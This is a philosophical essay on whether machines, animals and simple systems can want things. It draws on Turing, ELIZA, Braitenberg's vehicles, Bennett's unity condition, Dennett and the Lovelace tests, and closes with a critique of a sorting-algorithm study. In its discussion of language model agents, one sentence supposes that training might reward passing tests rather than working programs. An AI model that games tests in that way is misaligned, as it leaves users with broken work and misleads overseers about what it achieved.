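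According to field theory, then, guidance always comes from outside the thing that receives it. A person's goal can still be inside her, if a larger state of her brain guides a smaller part of it. But, like the torpedo, she has no part that generates its own direction.

Babcock and McShea think goals come in degrees, so they accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is minimally goal-directed. Nagel added a condition to his account to exclude such cases. Babcock and McShea also argue that the idea of a field is no broader than the idea of a mechanism, which scientists find useful. This is a fair defence of the word "field". But field theory still needs to explain which goal-directed things have wants, because people think that having a want makes a thing special in a way that having a mechanism does not.

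Babcock and McShea's claim that only the field directs also seems wrong. Two small robots near a lamp could be built so that one drives towards light and the other away from it. The same field surrounds both, but they have opposite goals because they are wired differently. Babcock and McShea do hold that the mechanism inside plays a crucial role and that a field isn't sufficient. A safer version of their claim would be that the field provides information about where the lamp is, while the robot's mechanism determines how it responds.

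### Could a computer have the right structure?

McShea applied field theory to computers in *Machine wanting* (2013). He claims that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not ideas or propositions. Since a chain of logic can only lead to another proposition, never to a want, he concludes that no machine that works by pure logic will ever want, prefer or care about anything.

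The premise is plausible, but the conclusion applies to few real machines. Proving that the heater ought to be on doesn't warm a room, but a computer that works through the proof is a physical object and can switch on the heater. Hill draws the same distinction when considering whether a want could be a running program, and answers that it would then not be a Turing machine, which only defines actions and doesn't perform them. This is a reason not to look for wants in a program on paper, but it doesn't rule them out in a computer running one.

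McShea doesn't rule them out either. He proposes that every goal-directed system consists of a smaller thing inside a larger field, which drives its movement but leaves it some freedom to stray and come back. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) illustrates this freedom with a helium balloon drifting around a room. The balloon determines roughly where the helium atoms are, but each atom can move anywhere inside it. McShea thinks that when a person acts on a want, the brain mechanism that generates the behaviour is probably inside a neural field of some kind.

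He says that one thing can in principle contain another virtually, so an ordinary computer might simulate behaviour driven by wants. A programmer might give a robot a slowly changing "low battery" state that influenced all its quick decisions without dictating any of them. The robot could stop to avoid a chair or look into a noise, and the state would still bring it back towards the charger. One could even describe a user's instruction to a language model agent this way, since it stays in the text the model works from and influences every step.

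McShea also sees reason to think that systems pursue goals better when the containment is physical, in which case machines that want things may need a new kind of hardware. Engineers could test this by building systems with physical and non-physical containment and comparing how well they recover from disturbances. But better recovery would show only that the physical system was better at pursuing goals. Jonas would still deny that it wanted anything unless it also had to keep itself in existence.

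## Whether understanding the mechanism removes the want

Biologists can explain how *E. coli* finds sugar in terms of a few proteins, and many people who follow the explanation feel less inclined to say that the bacterium wants the sugar. The same often happens with machines. But human brains are mechanisms too. If explaining a mechanism always removed the want, a complete neuroscience would show that nobody had ever wanted anything. We would ascribe wants to people now only because we don't know what goes on inside them.

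### Explaining and explaining away

Alan Turing described this effect in 1948, in a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, quotes his remark that how intelligent we take something to be depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, he wrote, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people might disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them has learned its rules.

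Turing illustrated this with chess. One person works a "paper machine" by following written rules for choosing moves, using pencil and paper. A second person, in another room, plays against either the paper machine or a weak human player, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing had tried something similar, and said that playing against such a machine gave a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive. The person following the rules would presumably not feel this. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we stop regarding what it does as thinking and see it as "unimaginative donkey-work".

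In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) set out to have this effect on his readers. The program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in what the user typed, split the sentence with a template, and put the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", keep the word between them, and ask what made the user think it hated her. It would have done the same with almost any other word in that place. When a user typed that her mother took care of her, it asked who else in her family did.

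A program that asks about the user's family seems to want to know about them. Weizenbaum wrote that once somebody explains such a program plainly, "its magic crumbles away" and it turns out to be a mere collection of procedures, each easy to understand. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and stops calling the program intelligent.

The explanation is a good reason to deny that ELIZA wanted to know about anyone's family, but because of how ELIZA's mechanism works, not because it has one. A therapist who wanted to know would notice if the patient didn't answer, and would ask again in another way. ELIZA matched the next sentence against its templates. If it found no keyword, it made an empty remark or brought back something from earlier in the conversation, whether or not the user had already dealt with it. Someone who had never seen the code could have discovered that ELIZA wasn't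 pursuing anything by giving it irrelevant answers, though the explanation made this quicker to find out.

Explanation doesn't always remove the impression either. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt close to ELIZA after Weizenbaum had told them how it worked and that it understood nothing. His secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, still insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it in private. So people can keep a mistaken impression after learning how a machine works, and they might also lose a correct one.

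### Fear in two wires

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made the contrast between builder and watcher especially clear in *Vehicles* (1984), where he imagined a series of small carts with light sensors and motors. The University of Worcester's *Ch6 Braitenberg Vehicles* describes one of them, vehicle 2a, which has a sensor and a motor on each side, with each sensor wired to the motor on the same side. The closer a sensor is to a light, the faster its motor turns. If a lamp is ahead and to the right, the right wheel turns faster and the cart veers left, away from the lamp. The cart also speeds up near the lamp and slows down in the dark.

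Braitenberg called this fear. If the builder crosses the wires so that each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it, which he called aggression.

Braitenberg warned that the carts would tempt us to use psychological language. In a passage quoted in Swarthmore College's *Cogs1 Spring 2007* (2007), he reminds us that there is "nothing in these vehicles that we have not put there ourselves". This is true, but it doesn't settle whether a cart is afraid, because fear could arise from how the parts are arranged, as an arch does from the arrangement of its stones.

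A better reason for doubt is that we can predict the cart's behaviour more accurately from its wiring than by assuming it is afraid. According to course notes from the University of Sussex, vehicle 2a may hit a lamp directly ahead. Both sensors then receive the same amount of light, so both wheels turn at the same speed and the cart drives straight. An observer who thought the cart was afraid of the lamp would expect it to swerve.

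Braitenberg also thought that people who analyse a mechanism from outside tend to overestimate its complexity, a remark quoted in Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015). If he is right, the explanation disappoints them because the mechanism is simpler than they guessed. This doesn't apply when the mechanism is as elaborate as they guessed. Course notes from Sarah Lawrence College describe a later cart with several kinds of sensor and a mixture of connections, some that speed the motors up and some that slow them down. According to the notes, which put both words in quotation marks, the cart has a system of "values" and "knows" what it likes. Each sensor the builder adds makes the description of the wiring longer, while "it likes warmth and avoids light" stays the same length.

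### Caterpillars and a dog-sized amoeba

Biologists had a similar argument about living things long before there were robots. Around 1890 the physiologist Jacques Loeb studied caterpillars that leave their nest in spring and climb to the tips of branches, where they find the first buds. They seem to be looking for food. Loeb put hungry caterpillars in a glass tube with one end towards a window. They crawled to the bright end and stayed there until they starved, even when there were leaves at the other end.

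Loeb called such movements tropisms. On his account, light falling on one side of an animal affects the muscles on the two sides unequally, so the animal turns until it faces the light. Braitenberg's explanation is much the same, and both succeed for the same reason. "They are looking for food" and "they go towards the light" predict the same behaviour on a tree but different behaviour in the tube, and the tube experiment showed that the second was right.

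The zoologist Herbert Jennings thought that tropisms explained much less of what simple organisms do. One of his examples was *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled creature containing green bodies that produce oxygen in the light. It swims readily into dark water when there is plenty of oxygen, but turns back at the edge of the dark when the oxygen is nearly gone. A rule based only on light can't explain the difference.

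Jennings nevertheless had a mechanical explanation. When something interferes with the creature's chemistry, it changes direction and keeps doing so until the interference stops. He saw no need to suppose it had any idea of oxygen. But he also wrote that if an amoeba were a large animal that people met every day, its behaviour would make them ascribe hunger and desire to it "on precisely the same basis as we attribute these things to the dog". *The Mental Life of Plants and Worms* (2014) calls this almost the opposite of Descartes's view that a dog's cries are mere reflexes.

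Jennings's remark is about what people would say, and he thought that nobody could verify claims about consciousness in animals. One could conclude that we should take the amoeba more seriously, or that our usual reasons for ascribing wants to dogs are weaker than we suppose. The remark shows that knowing the mechanism didn't stop Jennings from seeing the resemblance to a dog. He and Loeb agreed that these creatures contained mechanisms but disagreed about how simple those mechanisms were.

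### Does wanting depend on the observer?

Turing's remark suggests a more radical possibility, that there is no fact about whether something is intelligent apart from how observers respond to it. Proudfoot argues that his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a human in conversation, measures whether the interrogator is fooled. Proudfoot therefore disagrees with the many readers who take the game as a test of the machine's behaviour, and with others who take it as a way of gathering evidence about the machine's inner processes.

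Proudfoot reads Turing as thinking of intelligence the way philosophers often think of colour. On one theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Her version of Turing's criterion is that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game. An average interrogator is not an expert on computers. The words "in the actual world" exclude a machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation, which would be too large to exist. The criterion is only a sufficient condition, since Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail his test.

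Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, denies that this makes intelligence depend only on the observer. She argues that only some observers' responses count, and that the machine's own properties matter too. She finds a similar idea in Turing's writing on free will, where the observer is a teacher training the machine. Turing wanted to forbid this teacher any detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings.

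One could extend the idea to wants by saying that a machine wants something if it would appear to want it to ordinary people watching in suitable conditions. But a tomato still looks red to somebody who has studied optics, whereas by Turing's own account a machine may stop looking intelligent to somebody who has studied its program. So it matters whose response counts. Braitenberg's cart really does want to get away from the lamp if we choose people who know nothing about its mechanism. If we choose people who completely understand the mechanism of whatever they watch, it is possible that nothing, including other people, will appear to them to want anything.

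Turing's choice of uninformed judges makes some sense in his game. He hid the machine so that nobody would mark it down for irrelevant failings, such as an inability to shine in beauty competitions. But a machine's mechanism may be relevant to whether it wants anything. If we were asking whether a magician had really sawed someone in half, we wouldn't prefer the opinion of a person who didn't know how the trick worked.

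The idea also fits badly with the way wants explain behaviour. If Nora walks to the kitchen because she wants tea, something about Nora explains the walk, not the fact that observers would see her as wanting tea. A defender could answer that observers respond to real features of Nora, which explain the walk. But then it seems better to say that the want consists of those features, whether they are a pattern in her behaviour or a state of her brain.

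Turing didn't take every psychological word literally. He described training a simple machine with signals he called pleasure and pain. A pain signal cancelled a tentative entry in the machine's table of rules, and a pleasure signal confirmed it. He said his definitions did not presuppose feelings in the machine. Proudfoot points out that we could call the pain signal a cancellation instruction and lose nothing. The question about wants is whether we would lose anything by describing the mechanism instead.

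### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, asks what could justify explaining behaviour by thoughts and wants when a chemical explanation is possible. His answer is that wants can group behaviours together that chemistry can't. This justification depends on the mechanism and not on what the observer knows. Followers of Descartes could instead say that chemistry can't explain some animal movements, but this is false. Another possible justification is that we often don't know the chemical explanation and have to make do with wants, but Bennett thinks it would be "a sad day for belief and desire" if that were the best we could do.

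He turns this into a requirement, the unity condition. A system's wants are genuine only if there is some class of its inputs and outputs that meets two conditions:

1. A single account in terms of thoughts and wants covers the whole class. There is one kind of goal, G, and on each occasion the system did what it did because it thought this was the way to get G.
2. No single mechanistic generalization covers the class.

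A thermostat fails the second condition. We could say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, but we could also say that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. The second description covers the same behaviour, and we can explain why it is true without mentioning goals or beliefs. Bennett holds that when a single mechanical account matches an account based on wants in this way, the mechanical one should prevail and the other is false.

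An animal that hunts rabbits is very different. It may run, dodge, climb, dig, swim or keep still in response to something it sees, smells or hears. These behaviours belong together because each is a way of getting food. Bennett thinks it isn't credible that physiology would find anything else common to all of them but absent from behaviour unrelated to food. Knowing what the animal wants also lets us make a prediction we otherwise couldn't: "It will go after that rabbit somehow."

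The condition needs a definition of a mechanistic generalization, because in a loose sense the rabbit hunter also follows a single rule, which is to do whatever it has evidence will lead to food. Bennett defines a mechanistic generalization as one whose relevant inputs are all of one sensory kind and whose relevant outputs are all of one motor kind. "Evidence that something will lead to food" is not a sensory kind, because a smell and a rustle in the grass can both be such evidence without having anything in common as sensations. For a similar reason, "movements likely to get food" is not a motor kind. What counts as one sensory kind depends on how the animal senses the inputs. If all it detects is one characteristic smell of fear in other animals, its inputs are of a single kind, even if it seems to us to respond to many different signs of fear.

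Bennett allows some variation within a kind, if a few parameters can describe it. Suppose we find that a chameleon's tongue shoots out whenever a fly comes near, in a direction set by the fly's position. The direction varies, but a few numbers about the fly determine it. Bennett expects thoughtful people to say "Oh, so that's all it was!" when they learn this, and he takes this reaction as evidence for his condition.

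The condition explains why ELIZA and Braitenberg's cart lose their apparent wants when we understand them, without implying that everything would. Weizenbaum thought that a program loses its magic when it turns out to be a collection of procedures, but on Bennett's view, anything that has wants must be a collection of a great many mechanisms, which together make it notice ways of getting what it wants and take them. Descartes had argued that no machine could have enough separate organs to act well in every situation, as reason lets humans do. Bennett replies that Descartes had no idea how small the working parts of a brain are, and that two mechanisms can share most of their matter.

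Bennett rejects attributing wants when one mechanism is responsible for the behaviour, accepts it when there are thousands, and calls the cases in between "permissible but not very good". *E. coli* probably belongs near the bottom of this range, because one short chain of reactions controls its steering, although it has other mechanisms that help it feed, such as switching on the genes for digesting lactose when better sugars run out. For Jonas, who based wanting on an organism's need to keep itself going, the number of mechanisms would not matter.

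### Discovering the mechanism

Bennett holds that whether we can rightly explain an animal's behaviour by its wants depends on whether a single mechanism lies behind the behaviour, not on whether we know about the mechanism. The philosopher Donald Davidson took him to imply that discovering the mechanism could make such an explanation wrong when it had been right before. That would be odd, since the discovery doesn't change the animal, and Bennett answers that Davidson misunderstood him. If one simple mechanism controls the chameleon's tongue, the chameleon never wanted the fly, and the discovery shows that we were wrong to think it did.

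This raises the worry that we could never be confident that an animal had wants, because we know so little about nervous systems. Bennett thinks the animal's behaviour can be enough. Running, digging and swimming use different muscles, or the same muscles differently, and the animal may begin them because of a sight, a smell or a sound. One mechanism is very unlikely to be responsible for all of that. So not knowing the mechanism isn't a reason to ascribe wants, but it doesn't always prevent us from ascribing them.

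Christopher Peacocke, another philosopher, rejected the unity condition because it implies that a creature with only one way of catching flies can't be catching them because it wants them. Bennett replies that "only one way" could mean two things. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, he sees no strong reason to think the creature wants anything. If the creature always makes the same movement but can recognise its chance from many different clues, it does seem to want flies, but it also meets the condition, because its inputs don't belong to a single sensory kind.

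The reply works for the creature with many clues. For the other creature, Bennett relies on his intuition against Peacocke's. Someone who thinks a want is an inner state might say that the creature could feel hungry, be pleased to catch the fly and learn to go where flies are, even if it had only one way of striking at them. Much of this would affect its other behaviour, which would involve more mechanisms. If nothing else in its behaviour had anything to do with flies, it would be harder to say what difference the want made.

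Bennett uses the same method to choose between possible wants. When a monkey gives its leopard call, it might want the other monkeys to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it might only want them to climb trees. If it also calls when they are all in trees already, it may want them to believe there is a leopard, but it may also simply want them to be in trees, which includes staying there. Bennett would credit the monkey with a want about beliefs only if no simpler want covered all the situations in which it called. He doubts that anyone will ever have enough evidence to credit a nonhuman animal with such a want.

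### More than a coincidence

The unity condition is necessary for wants, but Bennett doesn't think it is sufficient. He imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities. These happen to be exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system, but he hates each one for a different reason. We can group Joe's hatreds by saying that he hates cities with wards, but this doesn't explain any of them or give us reason to expect him to hate the next such city he comes across.

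An animal could be like Joe. It might have many separate mechanisms that all happened to help it catch rabbits. We could then sum up its behaviour by saying that it wanted rabbits, but seeing it use some of these mechanisms would not help us predict its use of the others. Bennett holds that something explains behaviour only if it could have supported a prediction. So the want explains the animal's behaviour only if there is a reason why it has so many mechanisms that get it rabbits.

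If an animal's ancestors passed on certain mechanisms because these helped them catch rabbits, natural selection has probably preserved other mechanisms that do the same. The animal would probably also have other such mechanisms if a designer had put the first ones in so that it would catch rabbits. Bennett therefore disagrees with those, like Boden, who think a designer's purposes count against a machine having goals of its own.

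Learning can also justify saying that an animal wants something. Bennett imagines an animal that has a new goal because of an extremely unlikely set of mutations, and can learn from experience. We can predict that it will pursue the goal in new ways, because it will keep what works and drop what doesn't. This resembles Dretske's view that learning gives a state its role as a want, except that Bennett thinks evolution or design can take the place of learning. He accepts that a creature that can't learn could have wants if evolution had given it enough well-suited mechanisms, though it would be helpless once its surroundings changed.

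### Physicists from Mars

In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians of vastly superior intelligence who understand every mechanism in us. We are as simple to them as a thermostat is to an engineer. They can predict everything we do from the physics of our bodies, so they never need to take the intentional stance.

Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker decide to buy some shares. They can predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he places the order. Dennett argues that they are still missing something real if they don't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. The broker could have walked to another telephone or sent a letter. These are all ways of buying the shares, but nothing in the physics of fingers and air groups them together.

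Dennett also imagines a Martian and a human competing to make predictions. They overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the paths of an enormous number of particles. If the Martian didn't know about wants and beliefs, it would have no idea how the human had made the prediction from so little information.

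The Martians know every mechanism and expect every movement, and Dennett still thinks the broker wants the shares, so his argument doesn't depend on ignorance or surprise. He adds that the Martians could hardly do without the idea of wants, because they too observe, plan and communicate. His argument does rely on his view that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description. Someone who thinks wanting requires feeling could accept everything about the Martians and still ask whether the broker feels anything.

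### Where Bennett and Dennett part

Bennett and Dennett agree about the stockbroker and the rabbit hunter. Both think that we can use wants to group behaviours that physics doesn't group, and that the stockbroker and the hunter would still have wants after we learned the physics. They disagree about the thermostat. For Dennett, whether to say that it has beliefs is a matter of taste. Bennett has no patience with people who get furious about this, and thinks we can learn something from treating a thermostat as though it had wants, but he thinks it has none.

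Bennett's argument is stronger for a single thermostat. "The switch closes at 66 and opens at 70" is about as short as "it tries to keep the room close to 68", and it also predicts when the heater will come on. By Dennett's own standard for patterns, attributing a want to the thermostat adds little or nothing. Dennett has a stronger case with thermostats in general. Some use a strip of metal, others an electronic sensor, and their switches close at different temperatures. A householder who knows only that each tries to keep the room at its setting can predict roughly what all of them will do. However, Bennett's condition concerns the inputs and outputs of one system, so he could reply that this shows only that thermostats share a function.

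Deep Blue is a harder case for anyone who thinks that understanding removes wants, because its programmers understood all of its code. It handled chess positions of every kind, and no small set of features of a position determined its move. It looked ahead through possible moves and chose the one that led to the best positions it could find. This mechanical explanation covers how the program found moves that tended to win, but it doesn't replace the goal in the way that the two temperatures replace the thermostat's goal.

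### One formula or many mechanisms?

Modern AI systems are neural networks. Bennett's paper does not discuss these, so applying his condition to them goes beyond the paper. A network turns one list of numbers into another. Each of its units multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on. A language model does this through many layers, and the final numbers give the probability of each possible next piece of text. If we wrote out the whole calculation, with its billions of weights, we would have a single formula for everything the model does except the random choice among likely pieces of text.

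Language models don't fail the unity condition merely because the formula is one mechanism. The formula covers a model's behaviour whether or not the model is pursuing a goal, and applies when it repairs a program, writes a poem or repeats the same word. The laws of physics likewise cover everything the rabbit hunter does. Bennett's question is whether one mechanism unites the food-seeking behaviours in particular, so an explanation that applies equally to all behaviour doesn't count against a want.

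It is also wrong to conclude that billions of weights must amount to a great many mechanisms. Suppose an engineer trains a network with a million weights to control a heater, and it learns to switch the heater on at 66 degrees and off at 70. Those two numbers describe everything it does, and it doesn't want anything any more than the metal strip in a thermostat does. The "small number of parameters" in Bennett's definition are the ways in which inputs and movements vary, such as the position of the fly, not the weights. So we have to count the different rules needed to describe what the system does in pursuit of the goal.

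A language model agent repairing a program may encounter a failed test, a missing file or a user's complaint, and may respond by editing the code, searching the web or asking a question. Its inputs and outputs are all text, which could be counted as one sensory kind and one motor kind. That alone would not make its behavior a reflex, since a human programmer can do the whole job by reading a screen and pressing keys, and nobody thinks her work is a reflex. As with the animal that detects a single smell, we need to know whether different messages affect the model in different ways.

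Bennett's requirement that the pattern be more than a coincidence seems easier to meet. If developers used reinforcement learning to train the agent on programming tasks, they strengthened whatever led to a completed task, so we can expect it to have other ways of completing tasks that we haven't yet seen. The exact goal may be less clear, since the training might have rewarded passing the tests rather than making the program work. A model trained only to predict text is a less certain case. It may have learned many ways of repairing programs, but because programmers wrote about them, not because they worked. Even so, this isn't a coincidence like Joe's, since if programmers often use some method of repair, we have reason to expect that the model has learned it too.

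Looking inside the agent could count for or against the claim that it wants to repair the program. Researchers might find that it follows a few simple rules, such as trying the next item on a list whenever the word "error" appears. Its apparent want would then be explained away, as ELIZA's apparent interest in people's families was. Or they might find many different routes from messages to actions, with nothing in common except that they tend to lead to a working program. In that case, Bennett's condition would support the claim.

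Bennett suggests that wanting may require some physical overlap between the inner routes that serve the same goal. A giant table with a separate stored reply for every input would have no such overlap. In a neural network, overlap is easy to get, because nearly every output depends on many of the same weights. But suppose researchers found one inner state that tracked what the program was supposed to do and influenced the edits, the searches and the questions, and that when they altered this state, the agent began to work just as flexibly towards a different result. This would be a discovery about the mechanism, but it wouldn't be a mechanistic generalization in Bennett's sense, because the state wouldn't link one kind of input to one kind of output. Philosophers who think that a want is an inner state driving action could reasonably say that the researchers had found the want.

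## Whether surprising behaviour is evidence of a goal

A machine can surprise its makers, even if they wrote every rule it follows. Some people take this as a sign that the machine has a goal of its own. Others reply that it shows only that the makers hadn't thought their rules through. Versions of this argument go back to the first design for a general-purpose computer.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

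In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine has no pretensions to "originate anything" and that it can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Readers have usually taken her to mean that it can do nothing else.

Turing (1950) thought Lovelace's view that machines can't originate anything was reasonable for the machines she knew about, but he didn't think it settled what machines could do. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any later digital machine. If a digital machine can originate things, the engine could have imitated that machine.

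Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he answered. He explained that he often worked out what a machine would do hastily and carelessly, for instance by assuming that the voltage in two places was the same. By the time he ran the experiment he had forgotten the assumption, so the result surprised him.

Turing expected his critic to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from a creative mental act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He thought this led back to Jefferson's argument about consciousness. He added that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative mental act when it comes from a man or a book as when it comes from a machine.

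Turing's point is a good answer to someone who thinks that surprises from people show originality and surprises from machines don't. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to use surprise as evidence of a goal, because his list of things that can surprise us includes a book, and a novel can surprise its reader without having a goal.

Another of Turing's examples shows that behaviour can be surprising without a goal behind it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The program was unpredictable to everyone who hadn't seen it, but it didn't keep returning to any outcome or reach one by different routes.

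Even when a move is clever, a spectator's surprise shows only that she had thought it improbable. Suppose a chess program gives away its queen, which she takes for a blunder, and wins eight moves later. The sacrifice surprised her, but anyone would have predicted that a strong program trying to win would do so. A faulty program might also give away its queen, surprise her just as much, and lose. As with the robot and the lamp, the evidence for a goal is that it makes the whole course of behaviour more probable than a simpler rule does.

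### The Lovelace Test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues called Turing's reply to Lovelace, that machines often surprised him, "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. They accepted that computers do things we don't intend, because we aren't clever or careful enough or because the hardware occasionally fails. But they denied that computers originate anything in these cases.

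Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a stricter standard. They complained that Turing's imitation game encourages trickery, since the people who build programs to play it know very well that they are only trying to fool the judges. In their Lovelace Test, the judge is the designer. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

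1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from processes the machine can repeat, and not from a chance hardware error.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced the output from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

ELIZA fails the test because Weizenbaum could explain every reply it gave. The test also excludes the surprises caused by Turing's hasty assumptions about voltages, since he could have explained the results once he had checked his work.

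The main objection is that the third condition measures the designers' ignorance. The imaginary network with a million weights learned to switch a heater on at 66 degrees and off at 70. Before anyone discovers those two numbers, its designers may be unable to explain why it switches when it does, so it passes. Once they discover them, it fails, although nothing in the network has changed. If two companies built identical networks and only one had good tools for analysing them, its network could fail while the other company's passed.

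The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection, that the test doesn't specify how detailed the explanation has to be. Nobody can explain in complete detail how a long program produced a particular output, so if the test requires complete detail, every long program passes. If a rough explanation is enough, such as "it took the input, processed it and produced an answer", then no program or person passes.

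Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the opposite complaint, that no machine could ever pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could explain its output given enough time. Even if the system learns, its designer could work out what data it must have learned from. This is easier to believe of a story generator from 2001 than of a language model with billions of weights, and it again makes the result depend on how long the designer spends on the problem.

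Riedl's own test drops the requirement that the designer be baffled. A human evaluator asks for a particular kind of work and sets conditions it must meet. One of Riedl's examples is a love story in which aliens abduct the boy and the girl has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The evaluator can keep adding conditions until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the number of rounds it passes.

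Riedl's test still involves surprise, because an evaluator trying to expose the machine will choose conditions she expects it not to meet. But if the machine succeeds, the evidence in its favour is that it met many different combinations of conditions fixed in advance. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes success at the level of an average person as compelling evidence of intelligence. Such success is also some evidence that the machine's behaviour is directed at an outcome, though the evaluator chose that outcome.

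### Numbers that sort themselves

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, argues that a system can have goals nobody programmed into it, and that unprogrammed behaviour can reveal them. Much of his work concerns how cells build a body. For example, if researchers scramble the features of a tadpole's face, they still move to roughly the right places as the tadpole becomes a frog. A sceptic can always reply that cells are complicated and that some undiscovered mechanism explains the result.

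To rule out a hidden mechanism, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied programs that put numbers in order. Computer science students have learned these programs for decades, and the code leaves no room for such a mechanism.

Normally a single program looks at the whole list and moves the numbers around. Zhang and colleagues made each number a "cell" that moved itself by one of three rules:

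- A bubble cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- An insertion cell also swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only once all the cells to its left are in order.
- A selection cell has a target position, which is at first the left end of the list. It swaps with whatever cell is there if that cell is larger. If that cell is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

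The lists had 100 cells, and the researchers usually ran each experiment 100 times. All three rules sorted the list. In some runs, they "froze" one or more cells to imitate damage. A frozen cell couldn't start a swap. Some frozen cells could still move when another cell swapped with them, while others couldn't move at all. The researchers counted each cell in the final list that was smaller than its left neighbour as an error.

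With one, two and three immovable cells, lists of selection cells ended with an average of 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 errors. This is about the fewest possible, because a cell stuck in the wrong place usually produces one error even if all the others are in order, as the 9 does in 1 2 9 3 4. Lists of bubble cells ended with an average of 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37 errors. Bubble cells can't get past an immovable neighbour, so the cells on each side of it sort separately, and there is usually one error on each side of the immovable cell.

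Zhang and colleagues define a goal as any state that a system tends to reach despite obstacles. By that definition, a sorted list is a goal of these systems, since they reach it from any starting order, and the selection cells come as close as they can when some cells are frozen. But this isn't surprising, because people wrote the rules to sort lists. A selection cell gets round a frozen one because its rules make it try the next position when its target position is unavailable.

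Zhang and colleagues were more struck by two behaviours that nobody had written into the rules. They called one of them delayed gratification, which means moving away from a goal in order to do better later. James's Romeo can do this, unlike the iron filings. During a sort, the list sometimes became less orderly and then more orderly than before. They measured this by dividing each improvement by the drop before it.

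Zhang and colleagues realised that a system moving at random would also go backwards sometimes, so they checked whether the lists did so more when there were more frozen cells. For bubble cells, the average score rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For insertion cells, it rose from 1.10 to 1.13, 1.15 and 1.19. Selection cells showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the bubble and insertion lists went backwards more when they met frozen cells, rather than wandering at random.

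### Did the lists really go backwards?

Whether a list has moved away from its goal depends on how one measures the distance, as an example that is not from the study shows. The list 3 4 1 2 can be sorted using only swaps between neighbours that are in the wrong order. First, 4 and 1 swap. Then 3 swaps with 1 while 4 swaps with 2, which can happen at the same time when every cell moves itself. Finally, 3 and 2 swap.

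| List | Cells smaller than their left neighbour | Neighbouring pairs in order | Pairs out of order anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first column of numbers, the study's own count of errors, rises from 1 to 2 before it falls to 0, so the list seems to lose some order and then gain more than it lost. The number of neighbouring pairs in order gives the same impression. By either count, order drops by 1 and then rises by 2, which would give a delayed gratification score of 2.

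The last column counts every pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. There are four such pairs at the start, because 3 and 4 both come before 1 and 2, and the count falls at every step. The first swap put 4 and 1 in the right order and also brought 3 next to 1 and 4 next to 2. Those two pairs had been out of order from the start, but the study's measure didn't include them until they became neighbours.

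The same is true of any list of bubble or insertion cells. Swapping two neighbours changes their order but not the order of any other pair. These cells swap only if they are in the wrong order, so every swap reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by exactly one, and that number can never go up.

The study's figures support this. A list of 100 numbers contains 4,950 pairs, and in a random list, half of them (2,475) are in the wrong order on average. If every swap corrects one pair, sorting should take about 2,475 swaps. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2,449 for bubble cells, 2,483 for insertion cells and 2,476 for a mixture of the two. If some swaps had undone progress that later swaps had to make up, the averages would have been higher.

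Those averages come from lists without frozen cells, but freezing a cell only prevents some swaps, and every swap that still happens corrects a pair. The rise from 0.24 to 0.37 therefore reflects how frozen cells affect the order of neighbours, and isn't evidence that the list gave up progress to get round an obstacle. It would be interesting to know why the rise happens.

Unlike the other cells, Selection cells can swap with distant cells, and some of their swaps may really increase the number of pairs in the wrong order. But these are the cells whose backtracking had no clear relation to the number of obstacles.

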